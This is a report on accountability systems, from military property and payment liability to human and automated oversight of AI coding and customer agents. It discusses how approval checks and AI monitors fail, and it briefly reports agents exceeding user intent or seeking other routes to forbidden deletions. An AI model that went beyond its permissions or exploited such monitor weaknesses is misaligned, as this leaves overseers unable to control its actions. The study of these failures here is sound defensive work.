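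The main defence of the rule is that it gives officers a reason, and the standing, to refuse doubtful payments. In a case GAO decided in January 2004, certifying officers had twice questioned a bill for food at a staff event. GAO said it considered their views carefully because the law made them personally liable for the payment, unlike the officials who wanted it. In another case, a State Department officer had declined to pay an airline for evacuating embassy staff's pets from Kinshasa in 1991 because she thought it was a personal expense. She approved the bill two years later, during another evacuation, when the airline apparently threatened to stop carrying the staff. GAO relieved her of liability in 2003.

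These cases show that officers refuse payments, but not that they would have approved them if they didn't have to repay errors. GAO itself calls the deterrent effect "certain if indeterminable". Nobody appears to have compared error rates under this rule with those in similar offices where officials don't have to repay.

The rule may also make officers too cautious. Suppose a supplier offers a 2% discount for payment within ten days. An officer who pays the full price on the eighth day owes the government the missed discount. If he delays payment until the discount expires, he owes nothing, even if the delay was negligent. An officer worried about his own money therefore has a reason to hold up any bill he is unsure of, even though the delay hurts the supplier and the taxpayer.

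## Military property: signed receipts and layered responsibility

A certifying officer can owe the government money for bills he never examined. The US Army divides responsibility for its equipment much more finely. Officers and soldiers sign for shorter and shorter lists of property, so that in principle each can count everything on his own list. The Army normally makes someone pay for missing property only if he was at fault.

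### Five kinds of responsibility for one radio

Army Regulation 735-5 distinguishes five kinds of responsibility for property.

| Kind | Who has it | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Command | A commander, for everything in the unit | The post itself |
| Supervisory | Anyone in charge of others, for the property they use | The post itself, without a signature |
| Direct | The person who signed for the item | A signed receipt or a written appointment |
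| Custodial | A supply sergeant or warehouse worker, for items in storage | The storeroom job |
| Personal | Anyone who has an item for his own use | Having the item, with or without a signature |

The U.S. Army's *Property Accountability* (2023), a newer regulation, now sets out the everyday procedures for units, but 735-5 still governs what happens after a loss. "Accountability" in the newer regulation's title mostly means keeping accurate records, a narrower sense than Mark Bovens's.

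Suppose a brigade receives a $9,000 radio. The property book officer adds the radio and its serial number to the brigade's official record of its equipment. A captain who commands one of the companies signs a hand receipt, a list of the items she is taking over, and so accepts direct responsibility for the radio. While it sits in the company's supply room, the supply sergeant has custodial responsibility for it. The captain then issues it to a lieutenant, who signs a sub-hand receipt, and the lieutenant issues it to a sergeant, who signs another. The sergeant gives it to a private to carry, and the private has personal responsibility for it even if nobody asks him to sign.

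The people higher up remain responsible after these signatures. The private must not leave the radio on the bonnet of a truck, the sergeant must check that he still has it, and the captain must provide a room that locks and make sure the counts are done. Army Study Guide's *About the Property Book for Commanders*, an unofficial training presentation, sums up command responsibility as "Can't Delegate". If the radio disappears, an investigator can compare what each person did with the duty they already had. That makes it easier to judge people by their own contribution, as Bovens recommends.

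The arrangement also keeps each person's task small. A brigade of 30 companies, each with five platoons of four nine-man squads, has 5,400 soldiers and might have 100,000 items on its books. But the property book officer deals with 30 commanders, each commander with five lieutenants, and each sergeant with nine soldiers whose equipment he sees every day.

### Letting someone else sign

A captain has no time to collect every delivery herself. She can use DA Form 1687 to name people who may request and receive supplies for her, as the Army course text *Temporary Hand Receipt Procedures* explains. One U.S. Army post requires commanders to send its warehouse the form and the orders that gave them their command, presumably so that the staff can check who is entitled to delegate.

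The form lets the commander's clerk sign for her, but she remains responsible for the property. Suppose the clerk signs for 12 radios without opening the crate, and it contains 11. The property book lists 12 radios in her company, and she has to explain the missing one. As in the British *Carltona* case, the subordinate's act counts as hers, and she must also answer for choosing a careless clerk.

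### Counting the equipment

A receipt shows who had the radio on the day he signed, but somebody has to check whether he still has it. The most thorough count happens when one commander replaces another. The incoming commander wants to find anything missing before she signs, because afterwards she will have to explain it. The officials who approved Robodebt had no such reason to question what the previous official had signed.

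Between changes of command, units count their property in portions. The U.S. Army's *Policy Memorandum 14 Command Supply Discipline Program*, which applies at Fort Drum in New York, requires them to verify every item at least once a year, so a unit might count a quarter of its property every three months. It must count sensitive items, such as weapons, every month, and do a special count after signs of a break-in or if an item turns up in the wrong place. The company commander then has to reconcile the results with the property book. Units can check everything, and check some items more often, because so many people share the counting.

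### Who pays for a lost radio

A soldier who admits losing something worth less than a month's basic pay can sign a statement of charges and pay for it. His commander may ask him to do this but cannot force him, according to U.S. Army guidance. If he disputes his responsibility or the amount, the Army appoints an officer to investigate.

Before the Army can charge anyone, the investigator has to establish four things: the person was responsible for the item, the person was at fault, that fault caused the loss, and the government lost something. Fault means negligence or wilful misconduct, according to the Arkansas National Guard's *Soldier's Guide to Financial Liability Investigation of Property Loss (FLIPL)* (2025).

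Causation is often the hardest of the four to prove. Suppose a thief breaks into a locked truck and takes the radio the day after the private last used it. The sergeant neglected his duty by skipping his last three monthly counts, but the counts would not have stopped the thief, so he owes nothing. If the radio vanished at an unknown time in those three months, his defense is weaker, because a count might have revealed the loss while someone could still find the radio.

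The U.S. Army's *Financial Liability Investigations of Property Loss* (2015) lists areas where Army lawyers at Fort Knox frequently find errors in investigations, including the rule that the investigator must be senior to everyone he investigates and the requirement that the person charged broke a particular duty of care. Layered receipts also let each signer argue that someone else was responsible. In a case over $261,561.62, described in the Army Board for Correction of Military Records' *Record of Proceedings* (2024), a soldier argued that the investigation had shown neither negligence nor causation, and that holders of sub-hand receipts had physical control of the property.

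A soldier at fault usually owes no more than one month's basic pay, though he can owe more in some cases, such as when he loses his own weapon. A private who earns $2,500 a month and carelessly loses the $9,000 radio owes $2,500. A certifying officer has no such cap. He also has to prove that he took care, whereas the Army has to prove that a soldier was careless.

The Army's rule is less harsh on people who are merely unlucky, and it leaves soldiers with debts they can pay. But proving fault takes an officer's time, which can cost more than a small item is worth. In *Lying to Ourselves*, Wong and Gerras (2015) quote a colonel who said that units write such items off and later claim to have lost them "to the Pakistanis".

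### When the record is wrong

All these checks compare the equipment with the property records, and the records can be wrong even if everyone signs honestly. Reuters' *Too many trucks, too many zeros* (2026) describes how the Army ended up with more trucks in its records than in its motor pools. Staff who typed serial numbers into the maintenance system sometimes entered the letter O instead of a zero. The system recorded the mistyped number as a new vehicle, so it counted the same truck twice.

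The Army discovered the problem when it combined data from its property and maintenance systems. It also found extra zeros in its building records, which nobody had cross-checked, and supplies that were still listed after units had used them. These mistakes can cost money, because a base's repair budget depends partly on its recorded floor space. Comparing two sets of records is a cheap way to find errors, as the IRS's income matching shows, but the Army had more than 1,300 business systems in 2019. It now has about 200, and wants to use machine learning to catch recurring typing errors before they reach the accounts.

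The Defense Department as a whole failed its annual financial audit in November 2026, for the ninth year running, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organising finances* (2026). Auditors withhold their approval when they cannot get enough evidence that the accounts are right, so a failed audit does not mean that the property has disappeared. Fourteen of the department's 25 separately audited parts passed, up from 11 the year before, and they hold 56% of its assets.

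The department has 149 financial management systems, some of which run on 50-year-old code. To avoid relying on the oldest systems, officials drew statistical samples for the auditors from a newer database that combines 61 core systems. The chief financial officer, Jules Hurst, called passing the audit "a time problem", because AI lets auditors test more data. The department aims to pass as a whole in fiscal 2028. However, it has had no records of its own to test for some of its property.

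### Parts nobody signed for

The countries that fly the F-35 fighter share a pool of spare parts, which the US government owns until someone fits them to an aircraft. Two contractors, Lockheed Martin and Pratt & Whitney, manage the pool, and many of the parts are at more than 50 sites run by other firms, armed forces and agencies. GAO's *F-35 Program* (2023) found that the government had no complete record of these parts. The programme had originally left the records to the contractors. When its board declared in 2012 that the government owned the parts, the Defense Department made no plan to keep track of them.

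GAO warned in 2019 that the department had a limited understanding of which parts it owned. The programme office then spent about $12 million on an inventory, but still could not say how many parts were in the pool, where they were or what they had cost.

The chain of receipts broke when the government accepted a part and left it with a contractor. One contractor argued that its contract did not make it responsible for the part, because no contract change had formally handed the part back and it had in effect never signed for it. The Fort Worth office of the Defense Contract Management Agency, which oversees contractors, agreed. But another office of the agency, the programme office and the other contractor considered the parts government property in a contractor's care. The dispute had been going on since 2015.

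Whether a contractor accepted responsibility for the parts determined who checked what. The contractor that accepted it reported its losses in a government system, and the agency decided who was liable for each one. The other contractor kept spreadsheets and reported losses only occasionally. The Fort Worth office left most of the parts out when it reviewed that contractor's controls.

GAO found that the second contractor had lost more than 1 million parts, worth over $85 million, between May 2018 and October 2022. The programme office had reviewed less than 2% of them. The contractor had not yet reported about 940,000 of them, including 34 actuator doors that together cost more than $3.2 million.

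The lost parts cost an average of $85 each, so most were probably small items like bolts, and their total value is tiny beside the programme's expected lifetime cost of $1.7 trillion. But defence officials told GAO that the real losses might be much higher. Lockheed Martin said that the count covered the last two decades, according to Marine Corps Times (2023), while GAO dated the losses from 2018. The government had no records of its own, so it could not easily settle the disagreement. GAO did not collect loss figures from the contractor that used the government system, so we cannot tell whether clearer responsibility led to fewer losses.

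Some parts even change owner without a signature. A tyre on an Australian F-35 belongs to the Royal Australian Air Force until a mechanic removes it in Australia, when ownership returns to the United States. American officials had yet to decide what to do with nearly 300 worn-out tyres in Australia.

In March 2023 the Defense Department sent the contractor a contract change listing the spare parts as government property in the contractor's care. The contractor rejected the change 13 days later. The department promised to put the list in the next contract, but in July 2025 GAO was still waiting for an update, and all four of its recommendations remained open.

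### Certifying what nobody had time to do

Even where the chain is complete, signers need time to check what they sign for. Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras, both retired officers who taught or did research at the US Army War College, studied what happens when signers don't have that time. A 2002 study at the college had found that the Army required 297 days of training a year from company commanders, who had only 256 days available. In 2012 the Army's inspector general visited 16 locations and found none where companies could finish all their mandatory training and administrative tasks before deployment.

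Reporting less than full compliance was seldom acceptable, so officers reported work that nobody had done. Wong and Gerras discussed this with scores of officers, from captains to former brigade commanders. Many at first denied ever making a false report, but admitted to it after about 20 minutes. One captain described squads that picked their smartest member to take an online course nine times, once in each soldier's name.

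Property records were unreliable in the same way. A major recalled that early every morning in a combat zone, his unit reported all its sensitive items present, although nobody had come to check the weapons' serial numbers. Another officer said that units arriving in a war zone falsely listed equipment as missing so that the Army would send more. A captain joked that an audit would find most of what the Army was supposed to have, but that an "antenna" might be only the piece of plastic with the serial number on it.

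Headquarters staff knew that much of the data was wrong, and some had sent in false figures themselves when they served in units. Wong and Gerras argue that after signing so many trivial statements, officers stop seeing a signature as a moral choice and treat it as one of their "tools to maneuver through the Army bureaucracy". Each officer also decides privately which reports matter. Some thought it harmless to hide the accidental firing of a weapon, while others considered it a serious breach of discipline.

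Wong and Gerras did not choose their officers at random or count false reports, so they cannot show how common the practice was. However, the gap between 297 and 256 days does not depend on anyone's candour. The problem was not new, as a War College study in 1970 had also found widespread inaccurate reporting.

They recommend that senior leaders cut the number of requirements and stop asking for signatures on minor matters that the Army could check by sampling or auditing. They also want leaders to accept an honest report of 85%. As one officer pointed out, a commander who reports 85% looks like a failure if all the others report 100%.

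## How people supervise AI agents today

People usually supervise an AI agent by making it ask a person for permission. As a result, developers who work with agents can end up approving requests dozens of times a day in much the same way that Army officers certified training nobody had time to hold.

### Permission for each step

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix the checkout page of an online shop. The agent reads the relevant files and may first show her a plan, which she can accept or send back. It then proposes actions such as editing a file, installing a software package or running a test. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask her by default before running any command or changing any file. She could approve, refuse, or tell it to stop asking about that kind of command. The program logs the agent's actions. At the end, the agent gathers its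 edits into a pull request, a proposed change to the shared code, which a colleague may read before it becomes part of the product.

Government offices tend to approve whole projects instead. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials from six agencies. The units responsible for data protection and security typically approved a digital project when it started or changed, and did not supervise it afterwards. That may be enough for software that does the same thing every day, but an agent keeps making new decisions. Schmitz and his colleagues think the departments that use agents will have to supervise them continuously, although the officials said staff in those departments were often already overworked.

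### Forty-five times as much code

Claude, the model behind Claude Code, wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026. Anthropic disclosed the figure when it applied to go public, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 (*Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写*, 2026). The share was in the low single digits in February 2025, according to The Next Web (*Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*).

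The same filing says that each Anthropic engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If an engineer in 2024 spent an hour a day reading a colleague's code, reading all of it just as carefully would now take 45 hours. (For the second quarter, Anthropic had put the increase for a typical engineer at eight times. The larger figure may be an average that a few people running many agents pull up.)

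According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), nobody on the team that builds Claude Code understands the whole program, and Anthropic no longer expects them to. One pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, presumably done mostly by automated reviewers.

Anthropic also estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development, meaning that Claude does most of a task while a human supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that a person can do all of this without understanding the work.

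### The permission study

Approval fatigue is the tendency of people to pay less attention when they are asked to approve many actions, nearly all of them harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) has the best measurements of it.

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of requests to carry out a single action. As with IRS supervisors, a high approval rate does not prove that they are careless, because most of the requests are probably harmless. Users are willing to say no, since they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Some of the difference in rejection rates would exist even if users read every request, because plans give people more to disagree with and a rejection may only mean that the user wants a change.

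Many users avoid permission requests. By June 2026, about half of those who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let the agent run some commands without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm to find out whether people notice a dangerous command. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its "auto mode", in which a second AI model checks each action and blocks the ones it considers risky.

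The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automated checker blocked 937 (89%). We can calculate how often the two agreed from Anthropic's figures.

| | Checker blocked it | Checker allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the checker would have stopped 943 dangerous commands (89.6%), only 6 more than the checker alone. Those 6 were about 5% of the 116 that the checker missed, so the testers were even worse at catching the checker's mistakes than at catching dangerous commands in general.

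Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early, but only about 5% of those after 50 or more requests. The checker's rate did not change. Each tester saw only one planted command, so this comparison is between different people, and Anthropic does not say whether it chose the timing at random. Testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

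### How far to trust the result

The testers were doing a paid coding exercise, not working on their own projects. Real users may catch more than 13.6%, because they know which files matter and have more to lose from a command that would, for example, delete their company's customer records. But they may also face far more requests, since Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the program, according to Anthropic.

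Anthropic also sells Claude Code, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the tool can run safely without interruptions. Among its business customers, people who use auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests. An independent group could repeat the experiment fairly easily, ideally with developers working on their own code.

A checker can also achieve a high detection rate by blocking everything. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that in 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff, the checker blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones. But it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

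In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a pull request has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The user knows what she meant, so she can judge this better than the checker, if she reads the agent's request for approval.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so they may have used auto mode for safer tasks. An AI model graded the harm.

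Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and small-team customers in August, and announced in October that it would extend the change to most of its Claude apps. In this mode, a checker can block the agent's actions, and it returns control to the user after blocking three in a row or 20 in a session. At Anthropic, the checker has stopped an agent from deleting training jobs running on hundreds of AI chips. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but its own experiment suggests that they will do this badly unless they are rarely asked to.

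### Less comment on each line

Human attention has also become scarcer later, when colleagues review the finished code. Bodkin and colleagues studied public projects from 224 organisations that develop AI, comparing the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the period up to June 2026. The organisations accepted between 54,000 and 162,000 pull requests in each quarter studied.

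Reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code. The rate fell to 36% of its early-2024 level for changes with signs of AI use and to 46% for other changes. Over the same period, the median regular contributor's output rose by 183%. Multiplying the two suggests that the total number of comments stayed about the same or rose slightly, though this is a rough estimate because the figures cover somewhat different groups. Reviewers therefore seem to be spreading a similar amount of attention over much more code.

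Most changes still get some review. A person other than the writer formally reviewed about 80% of ordinary changes with no sign of AI use, the same share as before. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with signs of AI use, but this gap disappears when every contributor is weighted equally. People reviewed fewer than 30% of changes from 42 "fleet" accounts, which use automation to submit hundreds of changes a quarter. That share was about half in early 2024, though it fell less in projects that stayed active throughout.

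Comments are an imperfect measure of reviewers' attention. Reviewers may have less to say because AI models make fewer careless mistakes, or because an automated reviewer has already pointed them out. Developers also don't always disclose that they used AI, so some of the changes counted as ordinary probably came from agents. Bodkin and colleagues call the decline suggestive and propose testing directly whether developers can explain their work.

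Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in 2026 that he barely looks at raw code any more, and that he and his colleagues increasingly depend on AI models "even to perceive the world".

### Good records, few remedies

A detailed log lets people check the work of an agent they didn't watch closely, but reading it can take a long time. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes an experiment in which researchers asked a team of five agents which two American cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. Reading them would take about half an hour, longer than many people would need to answer the question themselves.

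Checking only the answer is quicker but can miss a bad method. At a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It used a single fly to represent all of them, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then for the group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer passed the laboratory's automatic test, but another fly could have given a badly wrong result. The scientists found the mistake only when they went through the agent's steps.

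A specialist can sometimes find a shortcut for checking an agent's work. For another task, the lead researcher plotted the positions of a fly's left and right legs, which should alternate as it walks. If they did not, he knew at a glance that something had gone wrong. But the curves would still look right if the agent labelled each movement one video frame too late.

Passi and Singh conclude that a supervisor needs to know what the agent can do, see what it is doing, control what it may do and step in before the damage spreads. They argue that agent makers concentrate on helping supervisors step in because a pause button is easier to build than a readable account of the agent's work. Users then risk becoming "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for a failure they could not have prevented.

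Logging an action also doesn't undo it. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public documents about agents, including technical manuals, governance frameworks and 46 research papers. They recorded how clearly each described what the agent could do and how people could stop, check or correct it.

| Feature | Clearly described | Partly described |
|---|---|---|
| Tools the agent uses | 40 | 15 |
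| Records of its actions | 37 | 23 |
| A check before consequential actions | 6 | 40 |
| An independent checker | 4 | 36 |
| A way to undo or repair an action | 2 | 38 |
| A way to challenge an action | 1 | 28 |

The gap matters most for people who never chose to use the agent. Suppose an agent rearranges a family's flights and cancels the wrong passenger's ticket. The airline may have a complete record of the cancellation, but the passenger can't see it and may not know that an agent was involved. She needs someone who can investigate the mistake and give her seat back. The record could be evidence for what Mark Bovens calls a forum, a person or body that can demand an explanation and judge it, but she has no forum to go to.

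Shi and DiFranzo chose detailed technical documents, and only one person did the main classification. The documents also cover only what companies and researchers have made public. An airline may have a good complaints procedure that no research paper on its software would mention. The low numbers therefore show that outsiders can seldom confirm that such remedies exist, not that the remedies are rare.

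### Should a person still approve?

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, thinks companies rely too much on human approval of AI agents' actions. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, he compares approvers to nurses in an emergency room. A new nurse responds to every alarm, but after weeks of false alarms even a good nurse starts to ignore them. Approvers will do a good job at first, he says, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job".

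Amazon gives each agent its own identity, so the company's logs show when an agent did something on a person's behalf and when the person did it themselves. The company still holds the person who deployed the agent responsible. It also limits what each agent can do, but The Next Web points out that none of these limits is foolproof. An agent without permission to delete a database may look for another way to remove it.

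Google Cloud's chief operating officer has described a similar shift in cybersecurity, from people approving each step to people overseeing an AI-led defence. IBM goes further and warns that putting a human in the loop can amount to "liability laundering". These companies all sell AI products, and customers will buy more if they do not have to pay people to supervise the products.

Amazon still uses human review. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that the company added reviews by senior engineers for changes made with AI after an agent drew bad advice from an outdated internal wiki and the company lost orders. This conflicts with Brandwine's view less than it may seem to, because a senior engineer who reads a few important changes has a very different job from a developer who clicks through a hundred commands.

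Approval also lets a person stop an irreversible action, such as sending a confidential file to a customer. Even a poor reviewer is better than none if there is no automated check. People may also try harder when they expect to answer for the result. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked an automated system's work more carefully. Anthropic's testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the evaluation was about what they approved.

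Another argument for keeping people involved is that they will otherwise lose the skill to supervise. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI instead of writing them. Eventually she may no longer notice when an important clause is missing. Some experimental evidence supports this concern. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code.

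But clicking "approve" does not maintain a person's skills. The lawyer in the example reviews every contract and still loses her skill. The World Economic Forum article recommends regular practice without the AI, just as airline pilots have to fly without the autopilot. This practice takes working time, and a company under pressure to produce more is likely to cut it first.

### What European law requires

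The law will require some organisations to keep people involved. The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Companies must design these systems so that people can understand the systems' limits, notice when something goes wrong, override a result and stop the system safely. The amount of oversight should match the system's risk and autonomy.

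The article does not require a person to approve every action. It comes closest to doing so for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for policing, migration and border control.

Companies do not have to comply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025, last updated October 2026).

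Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that regulators will find this hard to enforce, and that the Act focuses on the companies that provide AI systems and neglects other causes of the bias, such as the setting in which people use those systems. A developer who knows about automation bias may still stop reading approval requests after the fiftieth of the day. Her employer can do more about that than she can, by deciding which actions need her approval and how much time she has to consider them.

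## Triage and random audit applied to AI agents

An employer who wants staff to read an agent's approval requests carefully has to send them fewer requests, and so must decide which actions the agent can take without prior review. Government offices have made similar decisions in different ways for decades.

| Office | What gets a closer look | Random check | What findings change |
|---|---|---|---|
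| IRS | Returns with a high score for likely error | Yes, cut to 4,000 returns for tax years 2017 and 2019 | The tax due, and the formula behind the score |
| Patent office | Every application gets an examination | Yes, about 12,000 office actions a year | Sometimes nothing: in one sample, supervisors left 35% of errors uncorrected |
| SEC | Companies that managers consider risky, and every company at least once in three years | None described | The company's filing |
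| Military payments | Bills above a set amount | Allowed for small bills | The officer may have to repay the loss |

To avoid the gaps in the table, an organisation that runs AI agents would need a risk score, a random sample to test the score, and somebody whose job is to act on the results.

### Ten serious errors a day

Suppose an online retailer uses AI agents to answer customers, issue refunds and change orders. The agents take 100,000 actions a day, and 10 of those are serious errors, such as sending one customer's address to another. If each action takes three minutes to read, reading them all would take 625 people working eight hours a day.

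The retailer starts by having staff check 300 actions a day at random. They can expect to find

300 × 10 ÷ 100,000 = 0.03 errors a day,

or about one every 33 days, during which the fleet makes 330. A clean record would not be very reassuring either. If staff found nothing in a month of 9,000 checks, they could say with 95% confidence only that the fleet makes fewer than about 33 serious errors a day.

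The retailer then adds a risk score based on how much money an action moves and whether it sends data outside the company. Suppose 6 of the day's 10 errors are among the 1,000 actions with the highest scores. Staff who read those 1,000 will find all 6 if they recognise every error they see. Each action they read is 60 times as likely to be an error as one picked at random.

If the retailer used only the score, however, it would never learn about the other four errors or notice if they multiplied. Suppose a software update makes the agents quote an old returns policy, and they wrongly turn away 400 customers a day. These conversations score low because they move no money, so the risk review still finds six errors a day. A random check of 300 of the other 99,000 actions has a 70% chance of finding at least one wrong refusal on the first day, and a 91% chance within two days. The retailer can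 then add refusals to the score. Together, the two checks take about 65 hours of reading a day, which is work for roughly eight people.

Random checks are much weaker against rare disasters. Suppose one action in ten million deletes the customer database. The fleet would do this about once every 100 days, and a random check of 300 actions that day would have a 0.3% chance of including the deletion. Staff would have to read 50,000 actions a day to have a 50% chance of catching it, and even then they would find it only after the database was gone. A risk score should do better, since deletion commands are easy to recognise, but only if the check comes before the command runs.

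The retailer also has to choose what the score should predict. If the score ranks actions only by the money at stake, staff will read large refunds and miss leaked addresses. The IRS made a similar choice when it ranked some returns by wrongly claimed credits instead of total unpaid tax.

### Which actions can wait for a check

Checking an action afterwards is suitable only if somebody can undo it. A tax office can audit last year's return because the taxpayer can still pay what she owes. The retailer can likewise correct a refund or reissue a cancelled order, but it can't take back an address that an agent has sent to a stranger.

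*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, proposes letting automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions. A person would still review actions that are irreversible, high-impact or unfamiliar, actions that affect outsiders, and actions the system is unsure about.

*LatentRiskBench* (2026), a study of agents in business software, similarly separates actions with outside effects, which can be checked before they happen, from low-risk internal ones, which can be checked later or sampled. Its automated audit was fast enough for this, typically taking 0.43 seconds per action and finishing 95% of checks within 1.9 seconds. In one example, an agent was copying a draft promotional email containing internal prices to another company's marketing platform, an action that looked routine. The audit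 ran on records of finished work and blocked nothing, so the study does not show how well such checks would work on a live system.

Having an agent ask a person for approval also works only if the agent waits for the answer. If an agent asks a manager to approve a new supplier price but keeps ordering at that price in the meantime, it may have placed 200 orders by the time she refuses. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends putting human checks at points where a person can still change the outcome. It also recommends that each request include what is at stake, a question the person can answer in one line, the options with a recommendation, and the reason the system cannot decide for itself.

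*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people must supervise agents while the agents work instead of relying on later review, because people cannot reliably catch agents' mistakes by reading their output and some mistakes are costly or irreversible. This argument is strong for mistakes such as deleting a database or leaking addresses. For a wrong refund, the retailer can compare the cost of constant supervision with the cost of correcting the refund a week later.

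But an error that is easy to undo once may be hard to undo 100,000 times. The Australian government could in principle refund any single Robodebt payment, yet it took years to compensate everybody. Before the retailer treats refunds as reversible, it could rehearse reversing a whole day's refunds and time the process.

### Who draws the sample

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, told four AI models to send 1% of customer requests to a person at random and found that none of them followed the instruction properly.

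In one test, each model saw 1,008 invented requests with ordinary random ID numbers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol sent nine for review (0.89%), close to the target, but it picked them by their ID numbers. It chose five of the six requests whose IDs were in the lowest 1% of the possible range, four of another 13 whose IDs ended in unusually low digits, and none of the remaining 989. In a new batch, it chose 17 of the 18 requests with the lowest IDs and none of the other 990. The other three models chose four, two and zero requests.

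A fraudster who knew GPT-6 Sol's pattern and could influence his ID number would never face a review. An auditor who looked only at the share of requests the model selected would miss this and conclude that it was following the policy. When the models were told not to use the ID or any other part of the request, they selected nothing.

Giving the models a random number with each request worked. All four followed it in at least 1,004 of 1,008 cases, but only six of those numbers meant the request should be reviewed, too few to show that the models would reliably pick out rare cases. It would be simpler to let ordinary software choose which requests to review, without consulting the agent. The retailer should also record the seed for its random numbers before using it. The IRS failed to do this when it cut its audit samples.

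### When software can read everything

The IRS sees only what a taxpayer and a few third parties report, but a company can log every message and command from its agents and have another AI model read the whole log. *LatentRiskBench* estimates that this costs $0.0028 per action, so checking all 100,000 of the fleet's daily actions would cost $280.

People still have to judge what the checker flags, so human judgement is scarcer than reading capacity. Suppose the checker catches nine of the ten errors and wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless actions, the rate Anthropic reported for its own checker. Staff would receive about 409 flagged actions a day, of which 400, or almost 98%, would be harmless. That is better than reading 1,000 actions to find six errors, but the proportion of harmless actions would be similar to what Claude Code users see, who approve 97% of permission requests.

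An AI model can also prepare cases for the person who decides. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) proposes this for agents that trade shares and other assets. Ordinary software would keep the records, replay decisions and check the agent's account against the broker's. An audit agent, which could read the records but not change them, would pick out cases, reconstruct what happened and draft findings for a person to sign off.

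Sorting can shorten the queue for human review, but the shorter queue is useful only if it includes the important errors. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) tested automated monitors on 220 runs of an agent system that processed invented accounting documents. The monitors raised 10,453 findings. Fixed rules sent the 243 most serious to people and left the rest to automatic tracking and occasional sampling, which cut the reviewers' load by a factor of 43. However, the monitors could not tell documents with deliberately planted errors from clean ones, because faults in how the system's parts fitted together hid the difference.

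Overload also affects software and people differently. An overloaded person may keep approving cases without reading them, while an overloaded program leaves a backlog that managers can count. In *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias*, Arslan (2026) simulated AI models allocating hospital beds, with a separate AI auditor looking for biased decisions. When the auditor could review only one case per turn, it reached 65.6% of the biased decisions instead of all of them, but judged those it reached about as well as it had without the limit. Putting the riskiest cases first raised the share it reached to 91.7%. This was a small simulation with one older model, GPT-4o-mini.

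### Limits on reviewers, and errors planted to test them

Reid and colleagues propose a maximum workload per reviewer for each risk level and time period. The organisation would track how long requests wait, how many each reviewer approves per hour, how long she spends on each, and how often she overrules the agent or escalates a case. If requests exceeded the limit, the organisation would have to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. At the patent office, by contrast, the hours per application are fixed, and examiners cope with the pressure by searching less.

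To find out how much a reviewer can handle, Reid and colleagues suggest planting known errors among the real requests and counting how many she catches. An organisation can also take real past cases, have people with plenty of time establish the right answers, and compare these with what reviewers catch at their normal pace.

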